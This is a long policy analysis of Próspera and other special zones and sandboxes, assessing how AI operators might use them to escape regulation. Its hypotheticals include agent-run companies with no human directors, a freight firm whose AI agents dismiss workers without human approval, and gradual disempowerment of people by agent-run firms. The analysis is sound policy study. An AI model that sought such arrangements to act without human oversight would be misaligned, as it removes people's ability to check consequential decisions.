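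Investors would release the money as the project met milestones, which shows that they did not expect money alone to produce a site and a government willing to grant powers over it. The governments of Denmark and Greenland have both said that the island is not for sale, so even a very large offer would not have bought it.

After the Honduran Supreme Court ruled against the zone regime, an American company, New Land LLC, promoted a new project, Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, as a smart city at Brus Laguna in the Mosquitia, a region on the Caribbean coast. Its videos showed skyscrapers, and its website offered residence in return for investment. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Honduran outlet Contracorriente, reports that Miskito, Pech and Tawahka communities hold collective title to large areas of the region. The region also contains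 the Río Plátano biosphere reserve, a World Heritage site.

Residents said in July 2026 that nobody had formally consulted them. Rolando Eude, president of the indigenous council Diunat, replied that the project was not a ZEDE and was meant to bring economic development. Others said the talks had been one-sided and that any large project should follow the consultation rules in the indigenous land titles. The promoter took down part of the website after the criticism began.

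Eude may be right that the project is not a ZEDE, but then it is unclear where its autonomy would come from. According to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), Honduras's special zones were still legally void in September 2026. Without a new law, New Land could at most run a business park under ordinary Honduran law. The amount it has spent is not public. So far it has only advertised the project and become involved in a dispute with the people who live there.

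### Why some purchases worked

The table compares the cases by whether a state agreed, whether other governments accepted the result, and how much the buyer needed.

| Case | Did a state agree? | Did other governments accept the result? | What the buyer needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of convenience | Yes, by statute | Yes, under the law of the sea | A permissive rule, open to all | Over a century of use |
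| Citibank in South Dakota | Yes, by statute | Yes, because federal law required it | A permissive rule | Worked as intended |
| HavenCo | No recognised state did | No | A territory free of other states' law | Offline since 2008 |
| Liberland | No | No | A new state | No control of the land |
| Ledger Atlas | Only to a study | The question did not arise | A zone with its own guidelines | No sign of a zone |
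| Praxis | No | The question did not arise | A city with its own institutions | No site at the end of 2025 |
| Ciudad Blanca | No known grant | The question did not arise | An autonomous zone | Website partly withdrawn |

These cases are few and selective, and none is a private city that obtained its powers. Próspera did obtain them, so it is possible to get exclusive power. But in practice, the consent of the state selling the power appears to be necessary. The founders of Liberland and Sealand were willing to spend years on an unrecognised claim, and neither project could offer a business reliable law.

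A host government's consent is not enough if the buyer does business elsewhere. South Dakota could allow any interest rate, but Citibank benefited only because courts in other states had to honour the rate. A ship's flag would be of little use if every port treated the ship as stateless. Recognition elsewhere matters less to a factory or a hotel, because its business takes place inside the zone.

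The third difference is that Citibank wanted a permissive rule, while Praxis wants exclusive power and its own institutions. Citibank did not mind if other banks used South Dakota's law, and many did. A permissive rule is cheaper to buy because the state keeps its authority and can offer the same terms to everybody. A government can give very few buyers their own institutions, and its opponents can easily describe doing so as a surrender of the country.

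The freight company that wants its AI agents to dismiss staff and sign contracts without human approval would need only a law that allows this, not the power to govern a city. It could look for a small country willing to pass such a law in return for fees or jobs. The country might readily agree if most of the affected workers lived elsewhere. The first of the six steps may therefore be easier than the history of private cities suggests.

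Recognition by other countries would still be an obstacle. International law makes states accept one another's shipping flags, but no comparable treaty obliges a country to accept a foreign licence for an AI agent that dismisses workers on its territory. That country could apply its own labour law to the dismissals, as the United States applied its law to the Greek ship whose owner worked in New York.

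## How a company chooses the rules that bind it inside Próspera

Próspera lets a business choose the rules for its own industry, so a business that wants a permissive rule may not have to persuade a legislature to pass one. The zone calls this choice a regulatory election and bases it on the Industrial Regulation Statute, which it adopted in June 2019, according to the official gazette of Próspera ZEDE. Honduras has since repealed the law behind the zone, and Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2025) warns businesses that the zone's regulatory authority is now uncertain. The zone has still kept issuing rules.

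### Who has to choose

Only businesses in certain industries must choose the rules that bind them. Frazee's *Regulated Industries*, a page of the zone's guidance for businesses, lists ten as of June 2026: agriculture, construction, food, finance and insurance, health, energy, manufacturing, mining, waste management and private security. According to Frazee's *Regulated Industry Person*, farms, builders and food businesses are exempt if they have fewer than ten workers and earn less than $1 million a year. The duty to choose falls on people and companies that exercise independent, professional or expert judgment, so a contractor must choose but a bricklayer who follows the contractor's instructions does not have to.

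Every other business operates under common law, the general rules on contracts, negligence and damages that courts in English-speaking countries developed case by case. The zone's version, the Roatán Common Law Code, draws mostly on American model statutes and restatements, which are scholarly summaries of case law. Frazee, in *Regulatory Environment*, says this gives a business maximum freedom to operate as long as it does not injure others.

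### The four choices

| Choice | Standard the business has to meet | Who approves the rules | Damages if it wrongfully injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduran or approved foreign rules | The industry's rules in one named place, as if the business were there | Nobody, if the place is already on the zone's list | Ordinary |
| New custom rules | Rules that the business drafts itself | The council and the Technical Secretary, then CAMP | Ordinary, even while the council is still deciding |
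| Existing custom rules | Rules that an earlier applicant drafted | Nobody, because the zone has already approved them | Ordinary |
| Common law alone | Reasonable care | Nobody, because this is the default | Triple |

The list of approved places had 30 names in August 2023, including Dubai and Hong Kong, according to Frazee's *Best Practice Peer Countries*. For health businesses it has 34. A business has to name a particular town or city, because local regulations apply to it as well as national ones. It does not need a licence from that city, and it need not have worked there. Frazee's *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries* explains that compliance in good faith is enough. A firm that has chosen Houston's rules, for example, could hire a retired Houston inspector to swear that its work would have earned a permit. Frazee also advises businesses to define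 their activity narrowly, so that a company with cash machines registers for credit intermediation and avoids the rules for banks.

In 2021 Astral Codex Ten reported that a clinic operating under Norwegian rules would also settle disputes with its patients under Norwegian law. Frazee describes a narrower arrangement, in which the clinic adopts Norway's rules for clinics but remains subject to the zone's common law, including the duty to take reasonable care.

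A business proposes custom rules by presenting their full text at a public council meeting and showing where each rule comes from. Frazee's *Petition for Optimal Regulation* lists the other conditions. The business must write the rules so that any similar business could adopt them, explain how to check compliance, propose an objective way to measure whether the rules achieve their purpose, and protect the zone from liability for approving them. The rules must also protect people's legal rights at least as well as the other choices do. The council can refuse for any legitimate public policy reason. If it agrees, CAMP's review takes 15 days, compared with 60 for an ordinary statute.

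A business that files a petition in good faith can immediately operate under its own draft rules, before anyone has approved them. It still needs insurance, but it does not risk triple damages while the council considers the petition. Some businesses use custom rules. For example, the trustee company Motus elected a set called Próspera Fintech Regulation A (Próspera, 2025).

If a business in a listed industry makes no other choice, only common law applies to it. Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* reported in 2020 that companies wanting no regulation could accept triple damages instead. The multiplier is still three, but a business that loses a case also pays the other side's legal fees, and its owners, directors and officers are personally liable up to the value of their investment or their last year's pay, whichever is greater. Residents who deliberately commit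 fraud, assault, battery, trespass or contractual interference can owe penalties of up to ten times the damages and legal costs.

A company can still face detailed rules that it did not choose. The insurer can impose a long list of requirements on a company whose competence it doubts. In July 2025, Próspera ZEDE also issued a policy on standards of care for construction, which covers builders who rely on common law alone.

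### Insurance in place of a regulator

A right to damages is worth little if the business at fault cannot pay, so the zone makes insurance compulsory. According to Frazee's *Health Industry Regulation*, every full-time resident needs $20,000 of cover, for which the zone's own insurer may charge at most $260 a year, and a health business needs $500,000. Frazee adds that businesses in the other listed industries must also insure their operations, with some exceptions for farming, construction and food.

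The insurer is also supposed to do much of a regulator's work. An applicant describes its operations and their dangers, supplies the CVs of the people responsible and names an expert who will vouch for its compliance. The zone's insurer of last resort, Próspera Insurance Company, can refuse to insure a business if the risks are too high or the applicant seems unqualified, and a business without insurance cannot legally operate.

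If the insurer accepts, it first issues an interim policy that gives it wide discretion to inspect the business and intervene. An auditor studies the business and recommends permanent conditions within six months. From then on, an expert certifies compliance, usually every quarter, and the auditor checks the certificates at random, usually twice a year. The business chooses and pays the expert, but an expert who lies is personally liable for triple damages. A business that breaks the conditions can lose its policy.

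Próspera argues that insurers will find the right level of oversight because too much scrutiny is expensive and too little leads to claims. That is reasonable for accidents of moderate size, but an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. A health business that could do $50 million of damage costs its insurer no more than one that could do $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage above that limit.

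The argument also depends on competition among insurers. The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*, based on a visit in July 2024, reported that only one firm sold the policies and that Próspera owned it, citing Niklas Anzinger, a venture capitalist who co-founded Vitalia, a temporary community for longevity research inside the zone. A sole insurer owned by the promoter gains when businesses move in, so it has a reason to be lenient. It might still be strict, since a scandal would hurt the promoter, but the safeguard would then depend on the promoter's judgment rather than on a market.

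The basic policy is also limited to awards by the zone's default arbitration centre, so someone who won a case against a Próspera company in a foreign court would have to collect from the company itself.

### Gene therapy for sale

Companies selling experimental gene therapy have made the most visible use of this freedom. Minicircle, an American company, offers an injection that carries DNA into the patient's cells so that they produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Its customers are healthy people who hope to become stronger or age more slowly, and they pay at least $25,000. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends heavily on trying to reverse his own ageing, travelled to Roatán for the injection. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it and quoted a scientist's warning that it "will kill someone".

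Minicircle and a stem-cell clinic on the island first tested the injection on 43 people, with approval from the clinic's own review board. The company reported favourable results after three months, but no peer-reviewed journal had published the data when The New Republic's account appeared. A trial that small can reveal only common dangers. Even if no participant had a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could be as high as about 7 per cent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of people tested. Under American rules, a company must run larger trials that test whether a treatment works before it can sell it.

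Supporters of this system think patients die because American drug regulators are too cautious. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan told The New Republic that people have died waiting for approval of drugs that could have helped them, and she believes patients have a right to take unapproved medicines. Anzinger wants companies to sell a treatment first and show that it works afterward. Próspera advertises its own estimate that its approach cuts the regulatory cost of bringing a health product to market from about $300 million to about $300,000.

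Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies drug development, replies that the science is usually the hard part. He points out that American regulators let a company choose the patients, the disease and the dose for its trials. If a drug does not beat a placebo under conditions its maker chose, he sees little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

Leigh Turner, who directs a centre for health ethics in California, objects more specifically to Minicircle's evidence because people with a financial interest in the result wrote the report, the review board belonged to the clinic selling the treatment, and patients who come on holiday are difficult to follow up. Mac Davis, Minicircle's co-founder, answered that trial participants paid nothing and had blood tests at home, and that the review was similar to American practice. Those answers address some of Turner's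 points but do not remove the conflicts of interest.

A second company, Unlimited Bio, moved faster. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that it was selling a therapy for growing new blood vessels within six months of incorporating in the zone. He attributed the speed to Russia's 2011 approval of the therapy for poor circulation in the legs. Russia is not on the zone's list of approved countries, so the company probably relied on one of the two custom sets of health rules that the zone has approved. Most of the company's patients come from outside Honduras.

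Unlimited has also planned a trial of this therapy combined with follistatin. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *CALM-AF-AI*, it was to begin on 31 March 2026 with 12 people aged 45 to 75, all of whom would know what they were receiving. A trial this small, with no comparison group, cannot show that the combination slows ageing. Morgunov himself doubts that American or European regulators would accept human data from Próspera when deciding on such therapies.

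Businesses that sell anti-aging injections are a good test of Próspera's method because their customers are the kind of people it protects best. A patient who becomes ill after an injection knows who gave it, can add up the medical bills and can probably afford a lawyer. Even so, Astral Codex Ten noticed that the zone's code seemed to cap malpractice damages at $250,000. The method works less well for a patient who pays $25,000 for a treatment that does nothing. The patient may never find out, because nobody can easily tell how fast they would have aged without it.

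### A firm with no human directors

Suppose an entrepreneur wants to set up companies in Próspera that are run entirely by AI agents, with no human directors. The agents would sign contracts, hire contractors and decide how to spend the profits.

A company's obligations in the zone depend on its business. Neither software nor the management of companies is on the list of regulated industries. Próspera ZEDE has also published a long list of the zone's rules and notices, and none of the titles mentions AI. A company whose agents run an online shop therefore doesn't have to elect a set of rules. It passes a background check, signs the Agreement of Coexistence and, as a full-time resident, buys the basic $20,000 insurance policy. The freight company that wanted to let its agents dismiss staff without human approval would be in the same position, since freight is not a regulated industry either.

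Company law might still be an obstacle. According to Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera*, the zone took part of its code from the American Bar Association's model business codes, and the association's model act for corporations requires directors to be individuals. If the zone kept that requirement, the entrepreneur would have to use another legal form or get the code amended. A regulatory election would not help, because it changes only industry rules.

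Now suppose the agents run a lender. Finance is on the list, so the company must make one of the four choices. The requirement covers anyone who should be exercising professional judgment, so the company cannot avoid it by arguing that no human there exercises any.

If the lender chose foreign rules, it would look for a country whose lending rules do not require human managers. British company law requires at least one human director, but it applies to every kind of company, so a lender that elected British rules would probably not have to follow it. The lender would have to follow British financial regulation, which requires lenders to have senior managers whom the regulator has approved. Frazee admits that the line between general and industry rules is sometimes unclear, and the lender could ask the arbitration centre for a binding ruling.

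**New custom rules.** The lender would write its own rule, for instance one that lets software make every lending decision if it keeps a complete record. The lender would have to trace the rule to a published regulation or to principles of best practice, and propose a way to measure whether the rule works, perhaps by comparing defaults and complaints with those of human-run lenders. The hardest condition would be showing that the rule protects borrowers' rights at least as well as the alternatives do. The promoter's four council members could block the petition, but the lender could operate under its draft while the petition is pending.

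**Existing custom rules.** If the council approved that petition, every later lender could use the same rules without making the argument again. A principal could therefore wait for another firm to apply first.

If the lender chose common law alone, it would need nobody's permission for its rules, but it would face triple damages. Those damages are less threatening to a company without human managers. The zone holds owners, directors and officers personally liable, but in this company only the owners have money to lose, because an AI agent has no salary or savings.

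Suppose the agents wrongfully cost a customer $300,000, and the award is $900,000. A policy with a $500,000 limit might pay that much. An owner who invested $50,000 and drew no salary would owe at most another $50,000. The remaining $350,000 would have to come from the company, which may have little left. If it had nothing, the customer would recover $550,000, less than twice the loss.

Insurance is the most likely reason a firm run by AI agents would still need a human. Under all four choices, the insurer asks for the CVs of the professionals who provide the service and can refuse applicants who seem unqualified. The expert who certifies compliance must be a lawyer or a specialist in the field who accepts personal liability for fraud. An agent-run lender would therefore need at least one person to certify its compliance every few months, who would check the agents' work but not direct it.

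Finance also has a public regulator, the Roatán Financial Services Authority, but it has power over a lender only if the lender's chosen rules or insurance policy give it that power. The lender would probably have to accept the regulator's supervision to deal with foreign banks.

### Harm without a claimant

Damages protect people when somebody can show a loss and its size and decides to sue, but some harms fall on nobody in particular. Triple damages help when some victims never sue. A business that causes a loss *L* and has to pay triple damages with probability *p* can expect to pay 3*pL*, which is at least *L* when *p* is one third or more. The zone's rule can therefore deter a careless business even if two out of three victims don't sue, provided the business can pay.

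Gradual disempowerment may not give anyone a claim to damages that could be tripled. If thousands of agent-run companies honoured their contracts and outcompeted companies run by people, each person would lose only a small share of people's collective control over the economy, so no one would be the obvious victim. That share has no market price either. A person who sued would have no case, because common law gives nobody a right to remain needed, and courts don't compensate people for losing business to a lawful competitor.

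Próspera's supporters could reply that damages are only one of its tools, and that an insurer could charge more for dangerous activities before anyone is harmed. Astral Codex Ten asked Trey Goff, the company's chief of staff, about harms that can't be measured in money, such as those from reckless genetic engineering. Goff expected Honduran or international law to ban the worst of it and insurers to refuse to cover the rest. If they did not, he thought the zone would find a way to ban it, if only to protect its reputation.

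That answer relies on prohibition and bad publicity, not on pricing. Neither would help much here, because no law forbids a well-run company with no human managers, and the zone might well advertise it as a success. Insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, and such companies would make few, so insurers might charge them less than their human-run competitors.

Inside the zone, custom rules could control agent-run companies better than remedies that require a victim. The council could charge every such company a fee, limit the number of them or require a human director, and it may reject any petition on grounds of public policy. It could also add AI management to the list of regulated industries, as it did with private security in 2020, when CAMP approved the change within four weeks.

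Companies draft the custom rules that would restrain them. The promoter can veto any new statute, and it earns money when companies move in. People outside Próspera, who would bear most of the harm, have no vote on the council. The Agreement of Coexistence also promises full-time residents protection from later changes in the law that would harm them, so an agent-run company that had already become a full-time resident could argue that a new rule did not bind it.

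## What existing and planned zones allow AI operators to do

An AI operator gains from a zone only if the zone lifts a rule that would bind the operator elsewhere, and most countries have few rules written for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires the developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The study is a draft and leaves out the United States and China. Some of the gaps may close, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding duties for AI providers. For now, a developer could avoid compulsory testing in many countries without using a zone.

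Most of the rules that would still restrict an AI operator are general laws on employment, lending, medicine or personal data. Próspera dropped much of this law for all businesses, while Dubai's financial centre added rules for AI.

### Próspera's offer to AI agents

Próspera already invites AI agents to set up companies. According to Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, an agent can register a company entirely through the zone's public programming interface. The zone advertises this as "legal personality, not personhood". The agent gets no rights of its own and acts through the company, much as a human director would. It must pass the same checks as a human applicant on identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns the company), so the zone should know who is behind each company. Forming a company is the only function open so far.

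The larger plan is a sandbox, which lets firms test something under relaxed rules. The zone's newsletter, The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026), reported that Próspera was "exploring" one in which agents would incorporate companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire more legal personality. Próspera's staff had demonstrated the interface, presented their plans and asked for comments at a public meeting.

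The organic law requires Próspera ZEDE to publish its rules, which it does in an official gazette. None of the statutes it lists from 2018 to July 2021, or the notices it published from about autumn 2023 to 2026, has a title about AI or robots. A rule with a general title could still contain a clause about software, but the zone has no visible set of rules for AI.

The zone markets itself differently. The Uruguayan newspaper la diaria reported in August 2026 that its promoters present Roatán as a centre for biotechnology, robotics and cryptocurrency. The gazette contains a regulation on medical innovation and safety and a tax note on keeping accounts in bitcoin, but nothing comparable for robotics.

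An AI company in Próspera therefore benefits from the absence of rules, but it has no permission to cite if a customer later argues that running a business without human managers was careless in itself. An arbitrator would have to decide that under the common law. Some operators would prefer a written rule, and the zone could produce one quickly. Próspera ZEDE adopted its *Regulation Establishing Lump Sum Tax Regime* (2025) on 26 September 2025, sent it to CAMP on 13 November, recorded CAMP's approval 15 days later and published it on 2 December, 67 days after adoption. The Honduran Supreme Court had by then ruled against the whole regime, so the legal force of such a rule is in dispute.

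People with large interests in AI have put money into the project. La diaria, citing an article by Marco Cremaschi, names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among the sources of the project's initial capital of about $120 million. None of them sits on the zone's council, and investing does not by itself give them a vote on the rules. But they would have easier access to the promoter than most companies asking for a rule on AI.

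### Dubai's rules for autonomous systems

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) has had binding rules on AI since 1 September 2023, when Regulation 10 of its data protection regulations came into force. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) describes them as among the first legal provisions in the United Arab Emirates to refer to AI, so the zone had such rules before most of the country. Regulation 10 draws on the OECD's guidelines and on British and European data protection law, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026).

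Regulation 10 covers any system that processes personal data with some autonomy. DIFC (2023) treats the deployer, the person for whose benefit the system runs, as legally responsible for the data, even if another firm operates the system and the deployer never chose its purposes. A deployer cannot escape responsibility by saying that the software decided. The deployer or the firm operating the system must:

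- tell users, when they first use the system, which processing no human directs, what its purposes and limits are, and what safeguards it has;
- show on request how the system calls for a human when its processing might be unfair or discriminatory, or when the police or another authority needs the data;
- keep a register of the system's uses, including whether it makes decisions entirely by itself.

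The regulation also bans using a system commercially to process personal data unless humans have defined or approved the system's purposes, or the system sets its own purposes strictly within principles and limits that humans have laid down. Tighter rules apply to one class of high-risk processing, broadly the use of new technology that substantially increases the risk to people's data or rights. In these cases, the system may not set its own purposes and must meet the commissioner's certification requirements, and the firm must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer to oversee it. If the commissioner has not yet set certification requirements, such commercial use is forbidden.

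These rules would be a tolerable burden for the freight company from the earlier example. If it registered in the DIFC and let agents choose which workers to dismiss, the duties above would apply, because the agents would be using personal data. Under Regulation 10, humans stay in charge of a system's aims, but no human would have to approve each dismissal. The owners could set the aim, such as cutting labour costs by a tenth, and leave the rest to the agents. Regulation 10 would usually not apply when the agents bargained over fuel prices, because that involves hardly any personal data.

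Firms have reason to take the rules seriously. Noqta (2026), a less authoritative source than the law firms, reports that the deadline for compliance passed on 1 January 2026 and that fines start at roughly $25,000. Conventus Law's *UAE* (2025) adds that, since a reform in July 2025, people whose data a firm handles have been able to sue. According to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, the same reform expressly extended the data protection law to companies incorporated in the DIFC even when they process data elsewhere, so they cannot avoid the law by moving that work out of the zone.

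A zone may regulate more tightly than its host state to earn the trust of foreign regulators. The Dubai International Financial Centre's customers are banks and other firms that move data to and from Europe, and they benefit when foreign regulators trust the place where their data is held. The centre's 2025 reform made enforcement of its data protection law more like Europe's. A zone selling gene therapy to visitors needs that trust much less.

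Further amendments were in draft in 2026. According to the law firm Hadef & Partners, they would add safety (including safety from physical harm) to the design requirements, demand more expertise from the Autonomous Systems Officer, and let the commissioner recognise certificates from other bodies. The consultation closed on 18 July. The firm expects no major change in who is responsible for what.

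### Abu Dhabi and Astana

Two other financial centres resemble Dubai's but do not seem to have an equivalent of Regulation 10. Abu Dhabi Global Market applies English common law directly. Its 2021 data protection regulations give people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. This right restricts a lender's AI agents more than a trading firm's.

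Kazakhstan's national rules on AI are more specific than those of its Astana International Financial Centre. President Tokayev signed a law in November 2025 that bans some manipulative AI systems and requires labels on AI-generated content. It took effect in January 2026. The centre has its own courts and its own commercial law, modelled on English law, but the AI law probably applies to firms there because national law fills the gaps that the centre's rules leave. The centre might displace parts of the AI law by adopting its own rules on the same commercial questions, which would come closer to freeing AI operators from legal limits than anything in Dubai. It cannot replace Kazakhstan's criminal law.

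### Server halls under a foreign state's law

A data embassy is a server hall in one country that holds another country's data. The host's authorities promise to stay out of it, as they would an embassy. This protects the servers and the data on them, while the business that uses them stays where it is.

Estonia agreed to set up the best-known data embassy with Luxembourg in 2017. Cyberattacks had disrupted Estonia ten years earlier, and its government wanted copies of essential records abroad so that it could keep working even if it lost control of its territory. The servers are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state and hold copies of registers such as land, companies and population. It was unclear whether diplomatic law, which deals with embassies and their staff, covered a room of computers, so the two governments signed a separate treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter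 the room without Estonia's permission, and no Luxembourg court can have the servers seized.

Only a state can make such a treaty, and Estonia uses the hall for government records. The treaty would not protect a private company that rented servers in the same building.

A 2018 Bahraini decree lets foreign customers of the country's cloud data centres, including private companies, keep their data under the law of their own country. This reassures companies that Bahraini courts will not order the release of their files, but it gives them no new freedom, because the data stays under the law that already bound them at home.

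Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month's consultation. It would create three classes of hub:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, under that government's law and an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub has an operator, which can be a company, that serves customers under the law of a foreign state. That state must have an agreement with Saudi Arabia and must approve the operator.
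- A virtual hub belongs to a service provider in Saudi Arabia. Its customers' content falls under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has designated, and that state's courts can give orders about it.

A private company could therefore run an extended or virtual hub, or be a customer of one, but it could not write the law that applies inside. That law would always come from a foreign state, and Saudi Arabia would choose which states qualify. Despite its name, the draft is mostly about hosting data, and it contains no special permissions for AI systems.

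The draft might still help a principal who had already persuaded a small country to pass a permissive AI law. If that country had too little electricity and too few chips for a large operation, a Saudi hub could supply both while applying the country's law to the content. Saudi Arabia would first have to accept the country, and would have little reason to if the arrangement annoyed larger partners. The draft appears not to have become law. Noqta reported in 2026 that Saudi Arabia still had no AI-specific statute and dealt with AI through its data protection law.

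### Freedom cities and American sandboxes

In March 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, proposed a contest to charter up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. The Freedom Cities Coalition, which has close ties to Próspera, has since been the most active lobby for them. Próspera's Trey Goff joined the coalition's meetings with Trump's officials in 2025. The Charter Cities Institute has also promoted the idea.

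Supporters mainly want relief from federal approvals. They want companies in the cities to be able to test anti-ageing treatments without the FDA's prior consent, build small nuclear reactors without waiting for the nuclear regulator, and put up buildings without long environmental reviews. They mention AI mostly as an industry that needs land, power and fast permits, which makes sense because Congress has passed no general AI law that a city could suspend.

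California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, imposes duties on developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If Congress made a freedom city a federal enclave, where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction, state laws passed after the enclave's creation would generally not apply inside. Avoiding those laws could matter more to an AI developer than the exemptions that supporters talk about most, although a state could still try to regulate what the developer sold to its residents.

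A president can offer federal land but cannot suspend acts of Congress, so the cities would need a new statute to lift most of the rules. Congress had passed none by the end of 2025, and no such city appears to have opened since. The administration has instead offered sites under existing law. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its properties, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for AI data centres and power plants. Companies there may get land and permits sooner, but no special law governs what their AI does.

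American states already give AI companies limited relief from regulation without any zone. Texas opened a sandbox in January 2026 that lets the state waive some of its rules for up to 36 months, though not its core bans on harmful AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2* describes the usual terms of such schemes: applicants must show a benefit to consumers that may outweigh the risks, plan how to monitor for harm, and accept limits on the scale and length of the test. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would extend this approach to federal rules, with two-year waivers that companies could renew for a total of up to ten years.

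Delaware may go further than Próspera in letting AI agents run companies. A supportive commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that the state is proposing a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company, and plans to test it in a sandbox. Supporters argue that a registered company gives victims a defined party to sue. As with the agent-run lender in Próspera, that helps only if the company can pay.

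### What an operator can use now

| Offer | Status | Who can use it | Effect on an AI operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 10, Dubai | In force | Firms in the DIFC | Adds duties |
| Company formation by agents, Próspera | Open, but the zone's legal basis is disputed | Applicants who pass the checks | An easier way to register; no exemption specific to AI |
| Estonia's data embassy | In force | The Estonian state | None for private firms |
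| Bahrain's cloud decree | In force | Foreign cloud customers | Keeps home law for stored data |
| Texas sandbox | In force | Approved applicants | Waives some state rules for a time |
| Global AI Hub Law, Saudi Arabia | Draft | Foreign states, operators and their customers | Would apply a foreign state's law to hosted content |
| Federal waivers in the Cruz bill | Introduced in Congress | Approved applicants | Would waive some federal rules for a time |
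| Artificial intelligence company, Delaware | Proposed | Not settled | Would give agents a legal form |
| AI agent sandbox, Próspera | Advertised; under study in May 2026 | Not settled | Would widen what agents can do |
| Freedom cities | Advertised | Not settled | Might lift federal approvals and some state law |

An operator that wanted relief from one rule would probably do better in Texas than in Próspera. Texas can waive only its own law and only for a time, but nobody doubts its power to do so, and the operator's customers may already be there. Próspera would suit an operator that needs relief from many rules at once, or for longer than a sandbox allows. The freight company is in the second group because it wants its agents to manage permanently without human approval.

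## How Próspera's status was protected against repeal, and how the protection has held

A company that wants lasting freedom from a rule needs the zone's law to outlast the government that granted it. Honduras and Próspera's founders prepared for a hostile successor with guarantees in Honduran law, in a contract and in two treaties. One took office in January 2022, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law within three months. In 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the law *ex tunc*, as if it had never existed. Próspera still operates, and an international tribunal is considering what Honduras owes the promoter.

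### How the protections fit together

The simplest protection was to make repeal difficult. Removing the ZEDE articles from the constitution required the same two rounds of voting as adding them. Repealing the organic law required a two-thirds vote in Congress, and also a referendum if a zone had enough inhabitants.

If Congress repealed the organic law anyway, Article 45 was meant to keep it in force for existing residents and investors for at least ten years, or longer if a stability contract provided for it. After a repeal in April 2022, the ten years would run until April 2032.

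Article 45 has a weakness because it is part of the statute Congress might repeal, and one Congress usually cannot stop a later one from changing an ordinary law. Honduras Próspera answers that Honduran law has protected rights already acquired since the Civil Code of 1906. It adds that when Honduras abolished three earlier types of zone, it let existing investors keep their rights, and that at least one firm was still operating under an abolished regime almost 20 years later.

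The company obtained the longer term on 9 March 2021, when it signed a legal stability agreement with Honduras. The agreement lasts until 15 January 2064, or until ten years after the last change to the ZEDE law, whichever is later. It guarantees the whole legal framework to the company, its affiliates and all other lawful investors and inhabitants of the zone.

Tristan Monterroso, the Technical Secretary whom the company had proposed, signed this agreement for Honduras, as the organic law allowed. Honduras thereby accepted that any breach would be an unlawful expropriation. It also accepted the company's reading of the treaties, which is now one of the main points in dispute.

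The agreement let the company claim a fixed sum, originally $45 million, instead of proving its losses. An amendment on 18 November 2021, ten days before the presidential election, raised the sum to $150 million, growing by 10 per cent a year. On the same day, the zone approved adding about 323 acres at Pristine Bay, a resort the company had acquired.

A tribunal may doubt that Honduras really negotiated these terms, because the people who wanted protection from a future government had a large part in choosing who would speak for the state. The company can reply that CAMP, not the company, appointed Monterroso, and that CAMP had confirmed in 2017 that a Technical Secretary could sign such agreements.

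Honduras cannot change its treaties alone. CAFTA-DR, a free trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, has applied between Honduras and the United States since 2006. It requires compensation for expropriation and sets a minimum standard for the treatment of foreign investors. An American company that believes Honduras has broken these rules can take the country to arbitration without asking its own government to act.

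The 50-year guarantee comes from an investment treaty with Kuwait, which Honduras signed on 15 January 2014, a day after President Lobo appointed the first members of CAMP. Article 16(4) guarantees the constitutional provisions on ZEDEs and the organic law to Kuwaiti investors in the zones "for a timeframe of not less than fifty (50) years". This is why the date in the stability agreement is exactly 50 years after the treaty was signed.

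Próspera argues that because Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability, it owes American investors the same. The company relies on the most-favoured-nation clause in CAFTA-DR, a promise to treat one country's investors no worse than another's. The organic law had a similar clause for everyone operating in a ZEDE.

This argument is clever but not secure. The clause in CAFTA-DR compares investors "in like circumstances", and Honduras could object that a promise on paper to Kuwaitis is not treatment that any Kuwaiti investor has received. Arbitrators have disagreed about how far such clauses let an investor borrow terms from another treaty.

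| Protection | Promised duration | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds votes for repeal | No fixed term | Congress repealed the statute but not the constitutional articles; the Supreme Court annulled both |
| Transition period in Article 45 | At least ten years after repeal | Annulled with the rest of the statute; the company still claims it |
| Legal stability agreement | Until 2064 or later | Before the tribunal |
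| Kuwait treaty | At least 50 years | Its extension to American investors is before the tribunal |
| CAFTA-DR | As long as the treaty lasts | The tribunal is hearing claims under it |

The domestic guarantees depend on one another. If the ZEDE law never legally existed, Monterroso never held an office that could bind Honduras, and the stability agreement is void too. The treaty claims remain because a state cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. The company counts the annulment itself among the breaches it alleges.

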